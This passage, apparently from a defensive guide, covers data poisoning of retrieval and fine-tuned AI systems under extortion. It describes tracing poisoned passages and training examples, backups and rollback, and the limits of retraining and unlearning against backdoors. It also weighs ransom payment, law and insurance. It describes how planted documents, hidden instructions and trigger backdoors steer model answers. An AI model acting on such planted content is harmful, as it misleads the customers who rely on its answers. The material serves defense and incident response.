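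The RAGCharacter method reruns the logged question with parts of the input hidden. It first hides the text that matches the wrong answer. If the model still gives that answer, the software hides one passage at a time to see which matters most, then single sentences and phrases within that passage. Finally, it repeatedly halves the phrase to find the shortest text that the wrong answer depends on. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 phrases in each round, and by default stops after three rounds.

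Cui and Liu tested the method on six language models and five kinds of poisoning. They used character-level F1 to measure how closely the text it identified matched the planted text. Average scores were 0.86–0.98 on Wikipedia passages and 0.69–0.96 on a more varied collection of web pages.

These scores cover only cases in which the model repeated a planted answer. GPT-5-mini rarely did so because it declined to answer 88–97% of the attacked questions, which left few wrong answers to trace. Matching a wrong answer to a passage's text is also harder if the model rephrases the claim or combines several passages.

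Deleting only the passages behind one answer may not be enough. If the attacker planted 14 posts and the system fetches five, deleting those five lets others take their places. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Who Taught the Lie?* with RAGOrigin, which ranks the whole database by similarity to the question and works down the list, giving the model one batch of texts at a time. It stops once half of the batches it has tried fail to produce the wrong answer, usually after a few dozen texts.

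RAGOrigin then gives each of these texts a responsibility score:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

Similarity compares the vectors of the text and the question. Relevance measures how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and influence measures how likely the wrong answer is given the text. The software puts all three scores on a common scale, averages them, and sorts the texts into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, which it treats as poisoned.

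In tests on five databases with 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed less than 1% of the poisoned ones. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Deleting the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates to 0–1%.

An older tracing tool, RAGForensics, did about as well against most attacks that planted a false answer. But against four attacks that made the system refuse to answer, it missed 54–87% of the poisoned texts in two of the databases. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge each text, and instructions hidden in the poisoned texts caused the model to misclassify them.

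The researchers tested RAGOrigin only on answers they knew an attack had caused. Its last step always flags a high-scoring group of texts, even if nobody has planted any, so the provider still has to read them. Without that check, an extortionist could take credit for an ordinary mistake.

In the example, the search finds the forum posts, and the provenance records link them to the six accounts. The provider finds that 50 of its 5,000 fine-tuning examples came from those accounts. To check whether the model has learned the claim, the provider asks about the warranty again without giving the model any documents. The model answers "one year." This could be a guess, since many appliances have one-year warranties, so the provider puts the same question to a copy of the model from before March 3. That copy answers "I don't know." This suggests that the false claim is now in the weights as well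 as the index.

### Tracing an answer to a training example

Tracing a bad answer to its source is harder when the poisoned data has been trained into a model's weights than when it sits in a retrieval database. A retrieval system bases an answer on a few passages, and removing one and rerunning the query takes seconds. Each training example, however, may have slightly changed billions of weights, and the model has no record of which examples contributed to an answer. Finding out what the model would have output without one example requires retraining it.

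Researchers therefore rely on estimates. One method compares the direction in which each training example would push the model's weights with the direction in which the harmful answer would push them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made this fast enough for large datasets by using only the last four blocks of a model's layers and compressing the results. The researchers processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

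The method was tested on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It had to tell 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 similar secure ones by comparing them with the models' harmful answers on other subjects. The AUROC was 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Those figures would leave an investigator with a lot of work. Suppose a training set has 100 poisoned examples and 5,000 good ones, the provider accepts false alarms on 5% of the good ones, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.865, the method would flag about 47 poisoned examples along with 250 good ones. At 0.604, it would flag about 10 poisoned examples and the same number of good ones.

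The method also needs examples of the harmful behavior. A provider that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has none. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes another approach that starts from an affected input, but tested it only on image models. The approach alters the input and looks for training examples whose estimated influence on the result drops sharply. Retraining without those examples reliably removed the effects of three kinds of attack.

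A provider that tests suspicious examples by training a model on them alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a model trained only on a small set of poisoned examples might not learn a backdoor, while the same examples mixed with clean ones could produce a reliable backdoor. The clean examples had the same task and format but lacked the trigger, which helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered.

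### What to save

Tracing poison through a model's weights is unreliable, so the provider needs a saved model that was never trained on the poisoned data. It also needs a way to rebuild whatever has changed since that model was saved.

| What to save | Why the provider needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw data, as it arrived | To clean it again if the filters missed poison |
| Cleaned data | To see exactly what the model learned from, and to retrain it |
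| Index, with the version of the embedding model | To restore search quickly, since vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable |
| Checkpoints | To return to weights from before the attack |
| Code | To process data and train the model in the same way |
| Settings | To restore the assistant's instructions, filter thresholds and number of passages per question |
| Log of updates | To find out when each item entered and decide which ones to put back |

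A provider that rents its model can't save the weights, but it can record the exact version it used and ask the supplier how long that version will remain available.

An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to delete or encrypt any backup that the provider's machines can reach, and ransomware such as ENCFORGE could exploit that access. The provider can use storage that blocks anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. It can also keep a copy on a disk or tape that staff disconnect from the network after writing to it. Disconnected copies take longer to make and restore, and they are exposed whenever someone plugs them in, so it makes sense to have more than one.

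Neither protection makes a copy clean. A model that was already poisoned when the provider saved it stays poisoned, even in storage that nobody can alter. To restore a clean model, the provider also needs to know when the poisoning began and have a copy from before then.

The provider should practice restoring the whole service from its backups. Otherwise, it may discover only during an attack that a file is missing. It also needs a log of customers' deletion requests, because restoring an old backup can bring back deleted data, which the provider would then have to delete again.

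### Thirty daily copies, all tainted

Suppose the provider saves a copy every day and keeps it for 30 days. On April 22, its oldest daily copy is from March 24, three weeks after the first false posts, so all 30 are poisoned. The provider also keeps a copy from the first of each month, and the most recent clean one is from March 1. Restoring it means losing 52 days of updates.

The provider can work out in advance how long to keep copies. Let D be the number of days between the poison's arrival and its discovery, and let i be the number of days between copies. The newest clean copy may already be almost i days old when the poison arrives, and it ages another D days before anyone notices. To be sure of still having it, the provider must keep each copy for R days, where

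R ≥ D + i

With daily copies and a 50-day delay, R has to be at least 51 days, so the provider's 30 days were too few. With monthly copies, R has to be at least 81 days. The March 1 copy was only 52 days old because the provider happened to make it two days before the poison arrived. If the poison had arrived on March 31 and again gone unnoticed for 50 days, the newest clean copy would have been 80 days old.

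These schedules assume a 26-gigabyte model:

| Schedule | Copies kept | Storage | Longest delay it always covers | Most days of updates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, for 30 days | 30 | 0.8 terabytes | 29 days | D + 1 |
| Daily, for 90 days | 90 | 2.3 terabytes | 89 days | D + 1 |
| Monthly, for a year | 12 | 0.3 terabytes | About 11 months | D + 31 |
| Daily for 30 days and monthly for a year | 42 | 1.1 terabytes | About 11 months | D + 1 if D is 29 or less, otherwise D + 31 |

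The last schedule takes less than half the storage of 90 daily copies and covers a much longer delay in discovery. But if the provider finds the corruption late, it can lose an extra month of updates.

The provider can't know D before an attack, but it can estimate it by taking the length of its slowest routine check, such as the 40 nights needed to ask all 20,000 questions, and adding a generous margin. A backdoor can stay hidden for years, so it is also worth keeping a few copies much longer than any schedule requires. The provider should stop deleting old copies as soon as it suspects an attack. In the example, a system that deletes monthly copies after 60 days would destroy the March 1 copy on April 30, eight days after the complaint.

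### Putting back 52 days of updates

The provider first saves the tainted system as evidence and stops adding new forum posts to the index. It then restores the March 1 index and model on separate machines. If the stores issued a safety recall in April, the restored index won't contain it, so the provider has to add official notices issued since March 1 before customers can use the assistant.

Suppose the stores and manufacturers added 20 official documents a day and customers wrote 200 forum posts a day. Over 52 days, that is 1,040 documents and 10,400 posts. At one minute each, a person could review the documents in about 17 hours, but the posts would take more than four 40-hour weeks. The provider can restore the documents first, leave out everything from the six accounts, and quarantine the remaining posts until it has screened them.

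The provider can screen more precisely than it did in March because it now knows what the false claim is. It can compare every statement about the dishwasher's warranty with the official terms and look for other accounts with the same pattern of activity. But the attacker may have planted a second claim about a different product that nobody has noticed.

The provider can also use the answer logs to find customers it misled. If 30 people a day asked about the dishwasher, as many as 1,500 may have received the false answer over 50 days, and some may have paid for repairs that the warranty covered. Restoring the assistant corrects only future answers, so the provider must also contact these customers to help them.

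### Deleting, rolling back and retraining

The provider has four ways to remove false data, and each suits a different part of the system.

| Method | What the provider loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents from the index | Only those documents | Doesn't change what the model has learned |
| Roll back the model | All training since the saved copy | Needs a copy from before the attack |
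| Retrain without the poison | Computing and staff time | Any poison that remains in the data can have the same effect again |
| Remove learned material by further training (unlearning) | Some accuracy, in many cases | Often leaves part of the poison's effect |

Deleting the 14 forum posts is quick and should happen on the first day. The provider then has to ask the system about the warranty again, because RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that Copilot could still use a deleted document.

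Rolling the model back to March 1 removes everything it has learned since, including any poison the provider never found. This is the main advantage of a rollback over the other methods. But the provider will probably want to fine-tune the model again on the useful examples from March and April, which can reintroduce poison the provider missed.

Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining, often called the gold standard for removing data, puts the trigger back into the new model if the provider has missed any poison. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments where attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining failed to remove the harmful effects even when the researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated data. If the provider in the example found only 40 of its 50 poisoned examples, retraining without those 40 might achieve little.

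### How often poison survives unlearning

Unlearning adjusts a trained model to try to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. It is attractive when retraining would be expensive, but the evidence on whether it removes poison is mostly discouraging.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method every poisoned example, which a real provider would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None removed the poison completely. Some did well against one kind of attack but failed against another.

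The simplest method, continued training on clean data, worked fairly well against poison meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. But it usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, even when overall accuracy looked normal, so a provider that checked only overall accuracy could wrongly think it had solved the problem.

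Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common test of unlearning can give false reassurance. The test is meant to detect whether a model was trained on a particular example, and most of the methods appeared to work by that standard. The researchers then used poison made of faint random noise, which let them measure how much the model still depended on each poisoned example. With this more sensitive test, they found traces of the poison after every method.

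They suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more training. Poisoned examples also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean examples doesn't reverse the change. The researchers found support for both ideas, but only in much simpler models. Even their main experiments used a small image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger models.

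Another common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to avoid the attacker's answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four subjects, and a trigger makes it label a world news article as sports. These are its probabilities for that article:

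| Subject | Probability with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Sports (the attacker's choice) | 90% |
| Business | 7% |
| World news (correct) | 2% |
| Science | 1% |

The classifier calculates a score for each subject and converts the scores into probabilities. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the score for sports in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of sports, and raises every other subject's score in proportion to that subject's own probability. Business therefore gains more than world news at each step, and when sports loses first place, the classifier is likely to label the article as business. The trigger still works, but the classifier would pass a test that checks only for the attacker's answer.

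Chapagain and colleagues instead trained models to give the same output with and without the trigger. They then measured how far each model's accuracy on inputs containing the trigger was from that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer to the retrained model than the best earlier method did in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

Even where the new method came closer than earlier ones to matching the retrained model, a large gap sometimes remained. In one of those 30 cases, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the repaired model was right 46.8% of the time and the retrained one 78.5%. The best earlier method did less than one percentage point worse than the new one. The new method also has to estimate the trigger from poisoned examples that a filter has found, so it doesn't help a provider that has found none.

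An apparently successful repair may not last. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested models that had unlearned a set of facts and answered no questions about them correctly. After further training on 10% of those facts, one model's accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. In most of the models, even ordinary training unrelated to the facts restored some of the knowledge. The study used true facts rather than poisoned data, but its results suggest that weekly fine-tuning could also undo a provider's repair.

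Attackers can also interfere with unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a backdoor created by poisoning the data used for unlearning. The model appears to have forgotten the material but still produces it when a trigger is present. The provider should therefore protect the unlearning data as carefully as the original training set.

Still, unlearning can sometimes succeed where retraining fails. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one common kind of backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. It weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the other data, so it can disable a trigger that the unidentified examples share. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the original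 method, it didn't remove other kinds of poison. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

The appliance stores' provider has little reason to take that risk. It has a clean model from March 1, and fine-tuning it again on about 5,000 screened examples is a small job. A developer that finds poison in its pretraining data has a harder choice, because its last clean checkpoint may be months of computing behind the finished model. Unlearning may be worth trying first if the developer knows the trigger and can test whether the model still responds to it.

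## Deciding whether to pay

A payment is worth at most the expected loss it prevents, and a promise not to poison data usually prevents little. The provider can't confirm that the sender has kept the promise, and other people can still post to the same forum. Paying can also break the law. Most published figures show that the majority of ransomware victims now refuse to pay, though refusing can still be expensive.

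### The most a payment can be worth

Let L be the loss if the attack succeeds. Paying lowers the chance of that loss but may also attract further demands, with an expected cost of F. The most a payment can be worth is then

L × (risk if the provider refuses − risk if it pays) − F

The figures in this table are invented, and the last column leaves out F.

| Provider's defenses | Loss | Risk if it refuses | Risk if it pays | Most a payment can be worth |
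|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | 30% | 20% | $200,000 |
| Data checks that halve both risks | $2,000,000 | 15% | 10% | $100,000 |
| The same checks and good backups | $500,000 | 15% | 10% | $25,000 |

Checks and backups cut the value of paying by seven-eighths, even though the extortionist is no weaker and no more honest. Further demands could remove most of the remaining value. If paying adds a 20% chance of a second demand that costs the provider $100,000, F is $20,000 and the last ceiling falls to $5,000.

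The table also assumes that the sender can carry out the threat. If the provider puts the chance of that at only one in four, the expected fall in risk in the first row is 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. The ceiling is then $50,000, the same as the demand in the Monday email to the appliance stores' provider.

Nobody can estimate risks this precisely, so the formula is better at ruling out a payment than at justifying one. Even a payment that removed all the risk in the third row would be worth only $75,000. The provider can refuse anything higher without deciding how much to trust the sender. A small demand is harder to rule out this way, which may be one reason review extortionists ask for only a few hundred dollars. The formula also leaves out the harm to other companies when a payment finances the next attack.

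### Why a promise is worth less than a key

A victim can ask an extortionist to unlock a sample file before paying. If the victim then pays and receives a working key, they can restore the remaining files without the extortionist's help. Recovery can still fail, as it would have with JadePuffer, which never stored the key.

An AI provider cannot test an extortionist's promise not to poison its data, since even a list of planted documents may leave some out. The promise also has no end date, so the extortionist can break it months later from a new account.

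Even an honest sender can speak only for themselves. Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that this sender will cause the loss and, independently, a 20% chance that someone else will. The combined risk is

1 − (0.875 × 0.8) = 30%

If the sender always keeps the promise, the risk falls to 20%, as in the first row of the table. If the sender keeps it only half the time, the risk falls to 25%, and the maximum value of a payment drops from $200,000 to $100,000.

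By contrast, suppose an intruder has encrypted the provider's only copy of a model, and losing it would cost the same $2 million. Without the key, the loss is certain, so a key with a 70% chance of working is worth up to $1.4 million. That is seven times as much as the promise would be worth if it were certain to be kept.

Promises to delete stolen data are a closer comparison, and criminals have often broken them. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that when police infiltrated the LockBit ransomware group, they found data from victims who had paid. Secrets can also leak without the criminals intending it. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond, describes leaked chat logs from a group that extorts law firms in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The logs identified several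 victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

### When an outage endangers people

The best argument for paying is that people may be hurt while a system is down. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. If a decryption key could restore care days sooner, a hospital might reasonably pay far more than its financial loss.

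Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the US health system, had to decide whether to pay a ransom in February 2024, after ransomware disabled its systems. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals reported that the attack directly affected patient care. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress that he had decided to pay the $22 million ransom in bitcoin.

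Some services remained down for weeks after the payment. A criminal who said they had carried out the break-in complained that the group the company paid had kept the entire ransom. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to have the stolen data and demanded more money. Paying the first group didn't bind the others who had the data.

Danger to patients is a weaker reason to pay when the threat involves poisoned data. If a hospital's AI assistant might be giving false drug doses, the hospital has to stop using it whether or not it pays, because the attacker's promise doesn't make the assistant's answers safe. Staff can look up doses in the original documents while the provider restores a clean index. The argument for paying is stronger if the hospital has no such fallback, or if the threat is a traffic flood that the attacker can stop immediately. But ProtonMail paid to stop a flood, and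 the attacks continued.

### How often victims pay, and how much

These figures cover ransomware and stolen data. No comparable statistics exist for threats to poison AI systems, because no such case against a large provider has become public.

*Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on the security company GuidePoint's own negotiations. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) collects figures from the telecommunications company Verizon and from Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments. SC Media gives much higher figures from the security company Proofpoint.

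| Whose figures | Period or date of report | Share that paid | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | Just over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | About 28% | About $820 million in total |
| Verizon | 2026 report | 31% | Median continued to fall |
| Proofpoint | July 2026 | 54% worldwide, 58% in Britain | Not given |

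The rates probably differ largely because each company counts different victims. Coveware and GuidePoint count their own clients, who had expert help. GuidePoint handled only 29 cases, so its 21% is about six payments. A year earlier, half of its 18 clients had paid. Its cases tend to be severe, which should make payment more likely, so the low rate is notable despite the small sample.

Payment amounts vary even more. Coveware's *adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) put the median payment at $150,000 and the average at $1,880,612 for the previous quarter. The average then fell by 45%, because a few very large payments had raised the earlier figure, while the median more than doubled. Neither figure helps a provider much in judging a fair price.

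Proofpoint also found that 22% of the British organizations that paid faced further extortion. This figure supports including F in the formula, but it doesn't measure F, because some of those organizations might have received a second demand even if they had refused the first.

Coveware has some interest in advising against payment, since its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software. But its main argument doesn't depend on its own figures. A victim that can restore its systems is paying only for the attacker's promise, and usually still has to tell regulators and customers about the theft.

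### GMO's refusal

A subsidiary of GMO Internet Group, a Japanese internet company, rents out servers on which customers run automated currency-trading software. On October 20, 2026, the company discovered a break-in. The next day it suspended the service, and the intruders demanded about ¥8 billion and used customers' trading accounts to make deliberately losing trades, according to 林 (2026), in *「お名前.com」不正アクセス、補償申請約30億円に GMOインターネットが決算説明会で謝罪*.

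The Tokyo Reporter's *Tech giant GMO refuses $1M ransom demand from hacker syndicate* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, described a much smaller demand of $1 million, due by noon on October 27. The intruders threatened to publish customers' data and infect their computers with ransomware if GMO didn't pay. Claims Journal's *Trading Platform Rocked by Japan Hack, $50 Million Ransom* (2026) still gave the figure as $50 million a day after that deadline. The intruders may have lowered their demand, but it is unclear how the two figures are related.

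GMO Internet Group refused to pay the intruders, saying that payment would not guarantee that they deleted the data or stopped misusing it (*【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）*, 2026). It asked customers to back up their computers, disconnect them and unplug them before noon. Its chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, later added that money was the criminals' main aim and that he would do nothing to encourage them (林, *GMO熊谷代表、涙の謝罪会見でも“熊谷節”さく裂*, 2026).

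The attackers published one customer's information on October 27. They had threatened to release more every day, according to IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* (2026). On October 28, GMO confirmed that the attackers' website had shut down, according to Nippon.com's *(Update) GMO Internet Confirms Shutdown of Hackers' Website* (2026). The company had found no further releases by November 13. ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026) reports that GMO acknowledged that the attackers had deployed ransomware, but not whether it reached customers' computers. GMO offered $1 million for information leading to the attackers' arrest.

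GMO still expected direct costs of about ¥3.05 billion, nearly all to compensate customers for trading losses on 2,943 accounts. It also expected to lose about ¥300 million in profit for each quarter that the service stayed closed.

Those costs don't show that refusing was a mistake. The ¥8 billion demand was more than twice the direct costs. The $1 million demand, about ¥157 million, was far smaller, but paying it would not have reversed the trades. L in the formula includes only losses that a payment could still prevent, which for GMO were mainly the release of more data and attacks on customers' computers. Shutting down the website may have helped prevent that harm, most of which apparently never happened, but GMO couldn't have known on October 27 how it would turn out.

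### Sanctions and limits on payment

US federal law does not generally forbid private companies from paying a ransom, but it forbids payments to people and groups under sanctions. The Treasury warned in a 2021 advisory that it could penalize a company that didn't know the recipient was under sanctions. A provider that receives a demand from an anonymous email account usually can't rule out that the sender is under sanctions. The Treasury treats a prompt, full report to law enforcement as a significant reason for leniency. North Carolina and Florida bar their state and local governments from paying.

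British authorities can likewise fine a company for breaking financial sanctions without proving that it knew it was doing so. In July 2025 the government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other victims to notify it before paying. Those plans required new legislation.

The EU has no general ban on ransom payments. Its cyber sanctions prohibit giving money to listed people and groups, though they excuse a payer who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that the payment would break the rules.

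### Duties to report

A provider may have to report an attack whether or not it pays. These are the main deadlines.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure law (2022) | Companies that the final rule covers | Serious incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
| US securities rule (2023) | Companies listed on US stock markets | Incidents that matter to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters |
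| EU and UK data protection law | Organizations responsible for personal data | Breaches that may put people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Many larger firms in listed sectors, including cloud services | Significant incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, then a final report within a month |

The first row applies only once the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU's 72-hour data protection deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches.

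Legislators wrote most of these rules with break-ins and stolen data in mind, so poisoning may fall outside them. If someone plants false warranty terms in the appliance stores' forum, no personal data has leaked or changed, and data protection law probably requires no report. NIS2 fits better because it counts damage to the integrity of data as an incident. It requires a report only if the incident is significant, for example if it causes severe disruption or considerable harm to other people. One wrong return period would probably not qualify, but false safety instructions might.

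### Whether poisoning is a computer crime

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly send information or code to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it without authorization. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that the law counts any loss of integrity or availability as damage, whether to a program, a system or stored information. Courts have applied the law to traffic floods and to mass emails that disrupt a business.

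Poisoning seems to fit that definition, since its purpose is to make a system's data or answers less reliable. A defendant could reply that a forum post deletes nothing and that the provider invited the public to post. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that tricking a model with a misleading query is unlikely to count as damage, because the query leaves the files intact. That argument is weaker for poisoning, because a poisoned document or training example has a lasting effect. It may be stronger for someone who puts false text on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect it, because they send nothing to the provider.

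Another part of the act punishes people who exceed their authorized access to obtain information. Before 2021, US courts disagreed over whether breaking a website's terms of service could count as exceeding authorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read this part narrowly, as it did that year in *Van Buren v. United States*. The ruling matters less for poisoning, because a poisoner adds information rather than obtaining it.

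In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act generally covers changes to a computer's contents only if they impair its physical condition. The Computer Misuse Act is more relevant because it covers unauthorized acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that permission to post on an open forum doesn't extend to posts written to corrupt an index.

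A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize, at a minimum, altering or damaging data without right and seriously hindering a system by inputting data. Adding a false document doesn't alter any existing document, so a prosecutor might have to show that it seriously hindered the system. An attack that stops an assistant from answering would meet that test more easily than one that changes a single answer.

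An extortionist has fewer legal defenses than someone who only poisons data. US law separately prohibits threats to injure a person's property or reputation to extort money, and blackmail law in England and Wales covers unwarranted demands with menaces. A prosecutor can therefore charge someone who sends a demand without first proving that poisoning damages a computer, or even that the sender poisoned any data.

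### What insurance covers

A cyber policy may cover the ransom, the cost of restoring poisoned data, and claims from customers who relied on false answers, but a policy that covers one of these may not cover the others.

The extortion sections of cyber insurance policies often cover threats to corrupt data as well as threats to lock or publish it. They usually require the insurer's consent before the company pays, and they don't cover payments that break sanctions. The sections on restoring data often apply only after a security failure or unauthorized access. If the false data came through a public forum, the insurer could argue that neither occurred. The policy may pay to restore data from a backup but not to retrain a model.

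Some insurers now mention poisoning explicitly. In 2024 AXA XL announced a cyber insurance extension for companies that build their own generative AI models, and listed data poisoning among the risks it covers. The appliance stores' provider fine-tunes a rented model, so it would need to ask whether that counts as building one. Other insurers are reducing their exposure. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion could leave the provider without cover if a customer follows a poisoned safety instruction and gets hurt.

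Insurance can also distort the decision to pay. If a policy covers ransoms above a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 demand costs the provider only $10,000, so it may agree even when paying is worth at most $25,000 to it. Requiring the insurer's consent limits this problem, since the insurer pays the other $40,000. Many of GuidePoint's clients have cyber insurance, which the company acknowledges can affect whether they pay.

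An insurance policy's limit matters as much as its wording. GMO's policy would pay at most ¥1.1 billion, about a third of the company's expected direct costs, and in mid-November GMO still hadn't confirmed that the policy applied.
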